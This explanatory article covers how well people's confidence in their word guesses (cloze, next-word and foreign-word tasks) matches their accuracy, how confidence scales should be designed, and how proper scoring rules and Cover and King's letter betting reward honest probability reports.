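# How well people's confidence in their word guesses matches their accuracy

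## What is a word-guessing task, and what would it mean to judge one's own guesses well?

In a word-guessing task, a person must produce or choose a word that is hidden, missing, upcoming or unknown to them. Crosswords and many party games are examples. Psychologists use such tasks to study how readers and listeners anticipate language, teachers use them to test students, and computer scientists have used them to compare people with language models. In every such task, the person can also estimate how likely their guess is to be right.

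Judging one's own guesses is a form of metacognition, the psychological term for people's knowledge and judgement of their own thinking. A confidence rating is a judgement of a guess made before the solution is revealed. Self-evaluation is a broader term for any judgement of how good one's guess, or a whole set of guesses, was. How good these judgements are depends partly on the person, but also on what the task asked for and the method used to decide which guesses were right.

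### The tasks

Research on reading relies mostly on sentence completion, or the cloze task, in which a person fills in a missing word, usually the last in the sentence. In *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked people for the first word that came to mind and collected at least 100 answers per sentence. They explain the method with "Art liked milk and sugar in his ____", where most people would presumably write "coffee" and a few "tea". A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it.

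Guessing the next word of running text is harder. The person reads part of a passage, guesses the next word, sees the true one and moves on to the next. Nobody has chosen the gap for being guessable. *Learning to vary* (2025), a paper on training language models to vary their answers as people do, gives the example "There are now rumblings that". Only six of 39 people gave the most common next word, "are". Others wrote "can", "sound", "shake", "the" or "someone". The next word is hard to guess partly because "that" can mean "which" (rumblings that shake the house) or introduce a statement (rumblings that someone will resign).

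Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played the same game with letters in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He wanted to know how much information a letter of English carries, and a letter that readers can predict carries little. In the simplest version, the player guesses each letter or space once and then learns the answer. On a passage that begins "The room was not very light", one player got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%. Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more letters could plausibly come next. For example, the player missed the first three letters of "room" but got the "m".

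In some tasks, the word is present but hard to hear or read. A listener hears a sentence through background noise and reports its last word, or a reader tries to identify a smudged word. The guess depends on both what the person heard or saw and what the context makes likely. Hearing researchers therefore compare sentences like the one about Art's coffee with sentences like "Jamie looked at the bowl", where the context hardly helps.

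In some word-guessing tasks, people guess the meaning of foreign words. In *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, Hayakawa and Marian (2023) played pairs of foreign words with opposite meanings to 134 people who spoke only English. A participant might hear the Japanese words "nibui" and "surudoi" and have to choose between "blunt : sharp" and "sharp : blunt" (the first is correct). With two options, blind guessing gives 50%. Participants scored between 55% and 58% in Japanese, Mandarin, Thai, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian, and between 74% and 81% in French, Romanian and Spanish, where many words resemble English ones.

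In the last kind of task, people name a word from clues, as in a crossword. For example, the clue for "penguin" might be "flightless black-and-white bird of the southern seas". The setter has usually chosen the clue so that only one word fits, but in an ordinary sentence several words may fit.

### What counts as a right guess

Peelle and colleagues also used the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____". Of the people who completed it, 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee" and 8% "nest". Suppose the sentence came from a novel, and the novelist had written "swarm". Then 81% of people would be wrong, including those who wrote "hive", which is a sensible answer and was the most popular one.

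That verdict follows from exact-match scoring, which accepts only the word that stood in the original. This is the strictest rule and looks the most objective, but scorers still have to make decisions. Peelle and colleagues counted "bee hive", "beehive" and "behive" as one answer, and they read "deet" as "deer" in a sentence about a hunter taking the antlers from a dead animal. They changed only about 1% of all answers, but the changes affected more than half of their sentences.

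A more lenient scorer accepts any suitable word, so "hive" and "swarm" can both earn the mark. *Three Strategies for “Tailoring” Cloze Tests in Secondary EFL*, a study of tests for learners of English, applied both exact and lenient scoring to the same tests, with a list of acceptable answers for the lenient scoring. *Testing the test* reports four experiments in which exact and lenient scores correlated very highly, and concludes that teachers can use either.

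A high correlation between scores under a strict rule and a lenient one seems enough for ranking a class, but it isn't enough for studying confidence. It means that much the same students come out on top under both rules, and it could hold even if the class averaged 30% under the strict rule and 60% under the lenient one. An average student who expected 45% would then be overconfident by the strict rule and underconfident by the lenient one, with the same answers. Any claim that people overrate their guesses therefore depends on the scoring rule.

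Shannon's second version of the letter game instead counted how many guesses the player needed to reach the right letter. Out of 102 characters, the player needed one guess for 79, two for 8 and more than five for 8. By this measure, a person who guesses "hive" and then the correct word, "swarm", has done nearly as well as possible. The method suits letters because there are only 27 options, including the space, but it soon becomes impractical with words because the player may never reach the right one.

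Scoring can also give partial credit for closeness in meaning. *Electrophysiological evidence for the enhancement of gesture-speech integration by linguistic predictability*, a study of how gestures help people follow speech, used software to estimate how far each wrong completion was from the intended word, and converted that distance into a similarity score. If the intended word is "sofa", this method gives "couch" more credit than "refrigerator", while exact matching counts both as equally wrong. But a guess that scores 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so the question "how likely is it that you are right?" no longer has a clear answer.

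A guess can also be scored by its cloze probability, the share of people who gave the same word. "Hive" then earns 0.43 and "swarm" 0.19, whatever the novelist wrote. This measures how well a player matches other people's answers, which is a different skill from predicting a text. Even the best possible guess usually scores below 1, because people give different answers. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a collection of 619 German sentences, the most popular completion received 46% of the answers on average, with a range from 5% to 100%, so a player who always gave it would average 0.46.

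The crowd's answers are also an imprecise measure. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, point out that cloze probabilities usually rest on fewer than 100 answers, so many words that do occur in the text score zero because nobody wrote them. The review *Prediction in reading* adds that some participants answer carelessly or try too hard to be original, and that an untimed task leaves room for conscious strategy. Such strategy worries researchers who want to know what readers expect in the quarter of a second they spend on a word. It matters less for the study of confidence, because there people are judging their deliberate guesses.

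### How often people are right

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) counted how often people correctly guessed the next token in a text. Language models split text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word together with the space before it, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Players worked through random stretches of web text on a website they built for the task. After each guess, the site revealed the true token and asked for the next.

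Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. They were staff and advisers of an AI safety laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They weren't a representative sample of the public, but nothing suggests that they were unusually bad at the task. The count of guesses excludes the cases, about 6%, in which the answer was a line break or something else players couldn't enter.

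Practice did not help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The group is small, and comparing heavy players with the rest cannot rule out slow improvement. But their scores make it unlikely that the others scored 29% merely because the game was new to them.

Other tasks have produced similar figures. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 people guessed the words of a podcast transcript and got 28% right. In an older experiment they cite, eight people filled in missing words and got 26% right, though they could also see the text after the gap. The agreement is partly luck, since the texts and the units differed. Still, it is fair to expect someone guessing ordinary prose word by word to get about three in ten right.

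Accuracy varies widely around that average. Nair and Oh describe 216 sets of three sentences, in each of which the same word follows a very helpful, a moderately helpful and an unhelpful opening. In one set the word is "glasses", and the openings are "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across all the sets, people guessed the word about 91% of the time after the very helpful openings, 20% after the moderately helpful ones and 1% after the unhelpful ones. Accuracy also depends on the amount of context. In Shannon's results, the player's first guess was right 36% of the time with two preceding letters in view and 80% of the time with 100. To judge their own guesses well, people have to notice how much the context helps with each one.

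Shlegeris and colleagues took their title from a comparison between people and language models that is now dated. On the same text, GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56%, and the smallest model they tried beat all sixty players. Part of the gap arose because tokens are awkward for people to guess, and it narrowed considerably when they looked only at tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, they asked people for probabilities instead of guesses. Oh and Linzen (2026) take the human disadvantage as their starting point in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, and argue that large language models (LLMs) predict text too well to stand in for human readers. A model trained on a vast amount of text completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it.

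Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, ran a family of language models on the sentences of Peelle and colleagues and found that the larger models matched the human answers better. But even the best model gave a probability of only about one in four to words that three in four people had supplied. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so this shortfall may not apply to the leading systems.

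### What judging well would mean

In one of Shannon's experiments, the player worked backwards, guessing the letter before the ones already known. Shannon remarks that this feels much more difficult, yet 66 of 101 first guesses were right, compared with 70 going forwards. The remark was made in passing and no one recorded the player's confidence, but the result shows that a task can feel much harder even when people do almost as well at it.

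People's confidence can fail to match their accuracy in two ways. Suppose Ada and Ben each guess the next word of a text 100 times and get 30 right. Ada rates her confidence at 30% every time. Ben rates his at 90% for the 30 guesses that turn out right and 60% for the 70 that turn out wrong.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of guesses that are right at that level of confidence. Ada's calibration is perfect, because exactly 30% of the guesses she rated at 30% were right. But her ratings don't help anyone tell which guesses to trust. Ben's ratings do, because his discrimination, which is how well his confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones, is perfect. His calibration is very poor, though. His confidence averages 69%, but only 30% of his guesses are right, so he is overconfident by 39 percentage points.

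Which of them judges better depends on the use. Ada is more helpful for forecasting the total score, and Ben is more helpful for deciding which answers to ink into a crossword. Ben's fault is also easier to correct. Once you have learned his habits, you can read his "90%" as "right" and his "60%" as "wrong". Ada's number never changes, so you can't use it to tell which of her answers are right. Both qualities can be measured with exact formulas.

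Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, complain that researchers often conflate discrimination with calibration. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. They list metacognitive sensitivity, metacognitive accuracy, reliability and the confidence–accuracy correlation as other names for discrimination, and they group calibration with over- and underconfidence and metacognitive bias. A paper may therefore report good "metacognitive accuracy" for people who, like Ben, are far too confident.

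Weak discrimination on a very hard task does not prove poor self-knowledge, because even an ideal judge cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Fleming and Lau note that when somebody guesses purely at random, the right answers are flukes that introspection cannot detect. The foreign-word task comes close to this. Suppose a listener recognised the meaning of one Japanese pair in ten and tossed a coin for the rest. They would score 55%, about what Hayakawa and Marian found, and 45 of every 55 right answers would be luck. No confidence rating could separate those 45 from the wrong answers, but the listener could still be well calibrated by saying "50%" for every coin toss.

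Besides judging single guesses, a person can estimate their score on a whole set, such as "I think I got about 40 of the 100." Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, accept both kinds of judgement as ways to assess calibration. Only ratings of single guesses can reveal discrimination, however, because one estimate for the whole set doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They give the example of a person who expects to get 75% of a memory test right and does so, but is mistaken about which items those were.

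A person's judgement of their answers as a whole can differ from their confidence in each one. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?* describes experiments on multiple-choice questions in which the last option was sometimes "none of the above". When asked about the questions as a group, participants tended to say that this option made them harder and lowered their confidence. But neither their confidence ratings for single answers nor their scores dropped meaningfully. People probably judge the whole set using their theories about the task, but rate each answer using the item in front of them. A player who believes that they are "good with words" could therefore use that belief to estimate their total score and still be suitably doubtful about each gap.

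Besides theories, people can draw on feedback and on their confidence in single decisions to estimate their overall performance. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* reports that people did this in experiments with simple perceptual decisions. Participants preferred tasks that had given feedback on whether they were right over tasks where they had only their own confidence to go on. Word-guessing tasks differ widely in how much feedback they give. A player on the site of Shlegeris and colleagues saw the true token after every guess and could have kept a tally, while the people who completed the sentence about bees had no original word to check against and never learned whether "hive" was a good answer.

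## How should a scale for confidence or self-evaluation be designed?

In 1957, the psychologist Joe Adams flashed 40 words at ten people, showing each word ten times and a little brighter each time. After every flash, they wrote down the word they thought they had seen and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research on confidence, quotes his instruction to them that a rating is the percentage of guesses at that level of confidence that the person expects to be right. For example, about 70% of the guesses that someone rates at 70 should be right.

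If a rating is defined as the percent chance that a guess is right, people's ratings can be wrong. One wrong guess rated 70 doesn't show overconfidence, since about three in ten such guesses should be wrong. But someone who gets only half of their 70-rated guesses right is overconfident at that level by 20 percentage points, whatever they meant by 70.

A verbal scale can show whether people are right more often when they are more confident, but not whether they are overconfident or underconfident. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions for which he had noted how sure he was. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the predictions he considered "almost certain to be verified" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8% and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Cooke could clearly discriminate between more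 and less reliable predictions, but we can't tell whether he was underconfident about the doubtful ones, because "doubtful" doesn't stand for any particular percentage.

Replacing the words with numbers from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 doesn't solve the problem. In *Confidence in Recall in Paired-Associate Learning Experiments*, Nicol, Roby and Farrell (1967) showed people nonsense syllables paired with words, and later asked them to recall the word that went with each syllable. Participants circled 5 if they were positive of their answer, 1 if they were sure it was merely a guess, and a number in between if they were less certain either way. When the researchers plotted the percentage of right answers, the results fell below a line of "ideal" agreement in the middle of the scale. This may not be overconfidence, because nobody had told the participants what a 3 meant, and someone who used it for "about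 one chance in three" may have been perfectly calibrated. Converting a 1-to-7 scale into percentages after the experiment has the same problem.

A scale should give every point a probability in advance. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a six-point scale from 1961 on which the lowest point stood for a chance of 0 to 4%, the next for 5 to 19% and the highest for 80 to 100%. Such a scale can test calibration, but only roughly, because each point covers a range. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023), a review of how well doctors assess themselves, recommends wording such as "75% confident I'm right" for measuring over- and underconfidence.

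### The lowest sensible rating

A percentage scale should start at the success rate of someone who knows nothing. That rate is 1/k when people choose among k options, and practically 0% when they produce the word themselves, because a blind guess among thousands of words almost never succeeds.

| What the person does | Example | Sensible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a word | Completes "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____" | 0–100% |
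| Chooses from four words | Picks "hive", "swarm", "bee" or "nest" | 25–100% |
| Chooses from two meanings | Decides whether "nibui" means "blunt" or "sharp" | 50–100% |
| Judges a proposed answer | Rates the chance that "nibui" means "blunt" | 0–100% |

Participants may need to be told why confidence ratings on two-option questions have a 50% minimum. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) told people never to give a rating below 50%, because they should always pick the option they think more likely. Their longer instructions added that a lower rating would suggest "you goofed the first step".

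Some researchers nevertheless use the full 0-to-100 scale when a question has two options. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) describes experiments in which people decided which of two lines was longer and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Someone who answers 20 may have noticed a mistake after choosing, or may be using the low numbers to mean "I was guessing".

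*Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* (2022) used a scale labelled "guessing" at 0, "50%" in the middle and "definitely" at 100. Participants saw two patches of dots and tapped the scale under the one they thought denser. A guess between two patches has a 50% chance of being right, so a tap at 0 corresponds to 50%. If 100 means certainty and the scale is even, the middle corresponds to 75%, although it is labelled "50%". This doesn't matter for measuring discrimination, but it would badly distort calibration. If the ratings were read as percentages, a participant who tapped 0 for every pure guess would look underconfident by 50 points.

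### Half-range and full-range scales

When a question has two options, researchers can ask for confidence as a percentage in two ways. In the half-range format, the person chooses an option and then rates their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. In the full-range format, the researcher names one option and the person rates how likely it is to be correct from 0% to 100%. The formats are logically equivalent, because a listener who gives "blunt" 30% has implicitly given "sharp" 70%.

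People's full-range and half-range ratings are not equivalent in practice. In *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, Juslin et al. (1997) modelled people who have a sensible feeling of confidence but make random errors in turning it into a number. The model predicts more overconfidence with full-range ratings than with half-range ones, and they present data that show this pattern.

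For example, a listener might feel 55% sure that "nibui" means "blunt" but write down a number 20 points too low. On a half-range scale, the rating can fall only to 50%. On a full-range scale, it falls to 35%, which a researcher would read as 65% confidence in "sharp", the option the listener thought less likely.

Researchers can't safely convert ratings of single answers into ratings of a choice between them. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) asked people how confident they were that each of many general-knowledge statements was true. They then put the statements in pairs, told people that exactly one of each pair was true, and asked again. Suppose someone had given one statement 80% and the other 60%, and the two were independent. The chance that only the first is true is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is true is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Given that exactly one is true,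 confidence in the first should be 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. People's second ratings didn't follow this rule.

Researchers using an ordinary cloze task don't have to choose between formats, since people rate only the word they wrote. But the difference between formats matters when comparing tasks. If people seem more overconfident about foreign words than about missing ones, that may be because only one of the experiments used a full-range scale.

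### How many points, and which labels

More points on a scale would be useful only if people could tell that many levels of confidence apart. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff allowed answers with any number of digits, but in their longer instructions they warned participants that they wouldn't be able to choose sensibly between .703 and .704. In practice, people stick to round numbers. When 48 people in an earlier experiment could give any probability from .5 to 1.0, 35 of them each used only six values, and for 34 of those 35 the values were .5, .6, .7, .8, .9 and 1.0.

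Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, reported those figures and tested whether people do better with fewer levels. They gave 175 people 50 two-option questions on cards. Participants circled their answers, sorted the cards into three, four, five or six piles by how sure they were, and then gave each pile a probability. The change affected how people used the scale but hardly changed their calibration. Only half of those with three piles ever claimed complete certainty, whereas nearly everyone in the earlier experiment had done so at least once. Yet every group was overconfident by 11 to 14 points, and people were still wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain. The groups with three and four piles were slightly better calibrated than the others, but the difference could have been chance.

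Two experiments at Washington University varied the range much more widely, with scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. In the first, 96 students studied lists of 100 words and then judged whether each of 200 words was old or new. The new words were close associates of the old ones, such as "chair" for "table". When students called a word old with the highest possible confidence rating, they were right 87% of the time on the 4-point scale, 93% on the 5-point scale, 92% on the 20-point scale and 94% on the 100-point scale, but these differences weren't statistically reliable. In the second experiment, which used faces, the figures ranged from 94% to 98%. In one comparison across all levels of confidence, the 4-point scale did better than the 100-point scale for words, but this result wasn't repeated for faces.

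This is reassuring, but only about how confidence relates to accuracy in memory, since the students were recognising words rather than guessing them. The ends of the scales were labelled "not confident at all" and "totally confident", so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone was calibrated.

Verbal labels seem to work about as well as numbers for the same limited purpose. Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy with verbal and verbal + numeric confidence scales*, asked people to identify faces in two police-style line-ups. Some rated their confidence in words alone and others in words with numbers, on scales of two or four levels. Adding numbers made no difference to accuracy at any level of confidence. High-confidence choices were about as accurate on the two-level scale as on the four-level one, but for one line-up, low-confidence choices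 were right 7 percentage points more often on the four-level scale. *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, which reviews the small literature on eyewitnesses, also found verbal reports as informative about accuracy as numerical ones.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people distinguished true headlines from false ones less well in studies with 2-point or 6-point scales than in studies with 4-point scales. It is hard to see why both fewer and more points would make people worse at this, and the studies differed in other ways too. Participants also rated the headlines themselves, not their confidence in their judgements.

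The stronger argument against very fine scales is that many levels get few or no answers. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) used a scale with 101 levels and had trouble fitting a standard model of discrimination, probably because so many were empty. A person who fills 20 gaps can use at most 20 of those levels. Even with 11 levels, that person makes fewer than two guesses per level on average, so measuring calibration at each level requires a longer test or pooling several people's answers. Eleven levels, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, are still a good choice for free guesses, since people tend to use round numbers anyway.

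If a researcher wants a continuous scale, a line that people mark is better than a slider with a handle to drag, judging by *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales* (2026). A slider can also make answers ambiguous. If the handle starts at 50 and a participant leaves it there, they may mean 50% or may have skipped the question.

### What to tell people, and when to ask

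In *Another look at the relationship between phonetic symbolism and the feeling of knowing*, Koriat (1976) asked people to rate their answers about foreign words from 1 ("based on a totally wild guess") to 4 ("reasonably likely to be right"). He also told them to try to use each rating at least a few times. This instruction makes sense for studying discrimination, which requires ratings that vary. It also suits his labels, since "reasonably likely" is modest enough to fit many answers.

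The instruction to use the whole scale would distort ratings on a percentage scale. A well-calibrated person filling 20 hard gaps might never be more than 30% confident. If told to use the whole scale, they would have to rate some guesses at 80% or 90%, and the researcher would record the effect of the instruction as overconfidence. It is better to tell participants that they don't have to use every rating.

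The wording of the question can also shift the ratings. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-option questions. Some stated the probability that their answer was correct. Others imagined 100 questions about which they felt equally certain and said how many they would get right. The second wording, which is close to Adams's definition, produced lower ratings with less scatter and fewer claims of complete certainty.

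Lower ratings would make an underconfident person's calibration worse, but the wording has the advantage of reminding people what the number means each time they give a rating. Other cues can mislead them. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, compared three ways of asking for probabilities and found that the one with an irrelevant cue increased overconfidence and harmed calibration.

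A long explanation of calibration seems to add little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 33 people short instructions and 38 people three pages. The longer version compared a well-calibrated person with a thermometer, whose reading of 32°F always means the freezing point of water. It also showed results for two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who had each answered 72% of questions correctly. Paul was perfectly calibrated, while Baruch was right on 60% of the answers he gave 50% confidence and only 80% of those he gave 100%.

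The two groups' ratings were about equally good. Of the 71 participants, 66 were at least somewhat overconfident, and the researchers considered only six "pretty well calibrated". A definition is worth including because it makes the ratings interpretable, but it shouldn't be expected to eliminate overconfidence.

People who rate their confidence before guessing can judge only how guessable the gap looks, while people who rate it afterwards can judge a particular word, such as "hive", and consider what else might fit. Recording both the answer and the confidence with a single tap, as in the task with the dots, saves time but works only when there are few options.

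It is less clear whether a short delay before the rating matters. Fischhoff and colleagues' participants sorted all 50 cards before giving any probabilities, and they were about as overconfident as people who rated each answer as they went. This is weak evidence about timing because the sorting changed several things at once. Either way, people must give their rating before they see the solution, because a word tends to look more guessable once they have seen it.

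### When two people mean different things by the same rating

*The Psychology of Confidence* describes an 1895 experiment in which observers judged sensations on the skin and graded their confidence from A to D. When confident, some observers were wrong a third of the time and others only a fiftieth of the time, so an A from one observer was much more reliable than an A from another.

Such differences are partly stable habits. Koriat found that people's average ratings of their foreign-word guesses differed greatly and consistently from person to person. He attributed this to personal standards. Ronis and Yates found that people who were more confident about general knowledge also tended to be more confident about the results of basketball games. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), which used four tasks, people's average confidence was correlated between most pairs of tasks,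 and the significant correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.39.

People who are good at one task may be good at others, so some of the consistency in their confidence across tasks could be justified. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (2025) ruled out this explanation by adjusting the difficulty until participants scored about 71% or 72% on both a perception task and a memory task. Their confidence levels on the two tasks were still closely correlated.

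People may also choose their confidence ratings for social reasons. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015) points out that members of a group may raise their stated confidence to gain influence, while others adjust it to limit their losses if they are wrong. Rewarding accurate ratings is one way to counter such motives.

Many researchers standardise ratings to adjust for people's habits in using the scale. They subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, then divide by the person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Suppose Cara rates three guesses at 20%, 40% and 60%, while Dev rates the same three at 60%, 75% and 90%. After standardising, both have scores of −1, 0 and 1. The researcher can then pool their ratings to see which guesses people felt relatively sure of, without Dev's higher numbers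 distorting the result.

But standardised ratings can't show overconfidence. Everyone's average rating becomes zero, so it can no longer be compared with the share of guesses that were right. If Dev gave higher ratings because he knew more words, standardising removes that real difference. It is also impossible for somebody like Ada, who rated every guess at 30%, because her ratings have no spread to divide by. Standardised ratings can be useful for studying discrimination, but measuring calibration requires the original numbers.

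### Certainty and estimated performance

The percentage scale is also hard to interpret when guesses can be partly right. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, built an online game in which players explored street-level photographs of an unknown place and guessed its location on a map. In an early version, players rated their certainty on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers dropped the slider after about 1,800 games because they couldn't say what "65%" meant, or whether one player's 65% expressed more confidence than another's 60%.

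Adams's definition resolves that objection when a guess is simply right or wrong. It couldn't do so here because nobody had told the players what would count as right. A marker in the wrong French village, for example, is still in the right country. A player might be 95% certain that the location was in Europe and 40% certain that it was in France, but the slider accepted only one number.

The new version instead asked players to estimate their performance by clicking "Could be anywhere", "I know the continent!", "I know the country!!" or "I know the region!!!". The researchers scored the guesses on four matching levels: wrong continent, right continent, right country and right region. They subtracted the level achieved from the level claimed to measure each player's over- or underconfidence. One player correctly put the marker in France but claimed to know only the continent, and so counted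 as underconfident by one level. More than half of the players misjudged their level.

Players who claimed more precision had generally zoomed in further on the map, so their choice of level wasn't arbitrary. But the level doesn't measure how certain a player felt of being that precise. Two people may both click "I know the country!!" when one has recognised a flag and the other has a hunch about the vegetation.

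When near misses count, asking "How sure are you?" about a word guess mixes two judgements. A person who writes "couch" may be almost certain that the missing word is a piece of furniture to sit on, but quite unsure whether the author wrote "couch" or "sofa". A researcher who cares about both judgements should ask for two percentages, one for the exact word and one for a word with the same meaning.

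### Scales for self-evaluation

Self-evaluation scales differ mainly in what a person compares their performance with. After the solution appears, a researcher can ask people how close their guess was. They are then comparing two visible words rather than making a prediction, so their answer needs its own standard. Named levels like those in the map game (the same word, a word with nearly the same meaning, a word on the same subject, or an unrelated word) are clearer than a scale from "not close" to "very close". Independent judges can then sort the guesses into the same levels, and the researcher can see whether people rate their own near misses as closer than the judges do.

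A single number is enough when people estimate their total score. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (2025) asked people who had just judged 18 news headlines how many they thought they got right, from 0 to 18. Subtracting the true score from the estimate gives the number of headlines by which they were overconfident, so nobody has to interpret what a point on the scale means. The question takes seconds and suits classrooms and games where rating every guess would be tedious.

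The same participants also ranked themselves against other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant worse than 99% of people and 100 meant better than 99%. Of nearly 600 people, 130 chose "don't know". This is understandable, because ranking oneself requires estimating both one's own performance and everyone else's. A player who correctly thinks they got 12 of 20 gaps right will rank themselves too high if they wrongly believe that most people got only nine.

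Asking people to estimate their score and asking them to rank themselves against others can produce opposite biases. According to the same paper, other researchers have found that on easy tasks people tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Fu and colleagues left ranking out of their game partly because they couldn't have told whether players who ranked themselves wrongly had misjudged themselves or the other players. A ranking question is worth asking only if the study is about how people compare themselves with others.

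### A pair of scales for a 20-item cloze task

For a test with 20 gaps, a rating of each guess and an estimate of the total score would cover both levels of judgement. Before starting, participants should learn that only the original word counts and that spelling mistakes don't matter. The first question comes after each guess:

> How likely is it that your word is the one in the original text? Choose 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Of every ten guesses you rate at 70, about seven should be right. Choose 0 if your word has practically no chance and 100 only if you are certain. You don't have to use every number.

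The second comes after the last gap. No solutions should appear until participants have answered it, or they could simply keep count:

> You have filled in 20 gaps. In how many of them do you think you wrote the word in the original text? Give a whole number from 0 to 20.

Both questions use the same standard for a right answer, so the replies can be compared directly. If a person's 20 ratings add up to 900, they imply nine right guesses. If the same person then estimates a total of six, at least one of the two judgements must be wrong, and comparing each with the true score shows by how much.

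## Do bets and scoring rules make people report what they believe?

A well-worded percentage scale makes clear what each number means, but it gives people no reason to choose carefully or honestly. Some may click 50 to finish sooner, and others may want to seem modest or sure of themselves. Economists and information theorists have tried to solve this by rewarding people based on how well their stated probabilities match what happens. The formula for the reward matters, because under some that look sensible, people can expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs.

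### Why 70% can be the best answer

Suppose a player fills a gap with "hive" and believes the guess has a 70% chance of being right. If a researcher pays one cent per point of stated confidence when the guess is right, the player should say 100, since a higher number can only bring more money. The researcher could also reward doubt by paying the stated number in cents for a right guess and 100 minus that number for a wrong one. The player would then earn an average of 58 cents by honestly saying 70 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30) but 70 cents by saying 100, so the player should still exaggerate.

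A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest in expectation when a person reports the probability they believe. The quadratic rule is a common example. If q is the stated probability, written as a fraction, the rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars for a right guess and 1 − q² dollars for a wrong one. Someone who believes that the chance is p therefore expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

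The player chooses only q, which appears only in the last term on the right. That term subtracts the squared distance between the stated probability and the believed one, so the player does best by making the distance zero. For a player who believes 70%, the payments in cents are:

| Stated confidence | Quadratic rule, if right | Quadratic rule, if wrong | Quadratic rule, on average | Stated-number reward, on average |
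|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 78 | 54 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | **79** | 58 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 78 | 62 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 | 66 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 | **70** |

Under the quadratic rule, a player's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty over many guesses is the Brier score, so lower scores are better.

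The logarithmic rule gives a reward of log q for a right guess and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q equals p. So 70% is again the best answer for someone who believes 70%. The two rules differ most on extreme claims. A player who says 100% and is wrong gets nothing under the quadratic rule but has an infinite loss under the logarithmic one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

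### Betting on the next letter

The order of a player's guesses in Shannon's letter game doesn't show how sure the player was. Someone whose first guess is "e" may think it 40% likely or 95% likely. Mahoney explains in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that this is why Shannon could only put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Entropy here is the average amount of information per character, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

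In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) replaced the guesses with bets. Before each character, a player divides all their capital among the 26 letters and the space. The game pays back 27 times the stake on the character that comes next, and the player loses the other stakes. Someone who knew no English could bet the same amount on all 27 characters and always break even.

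Over a long text, players can expect their capital to grow fastest if the share they bet on each character equals the probability they believe it has. Suppose a player thinks the next character is "e" with a probability of 70% and "a" with 30%. Betting everything on "e" gives the highest expected winnings from a single round, but the first "a" would leave the player with nothing to bet. If the player keeps meeting such situations and is right about the probabilities, a 70/30 split does best, multiplying the capital by about 14.7 per round, compared with 13.5 for a 50/50 split and 12.6 for a 90/10 split.

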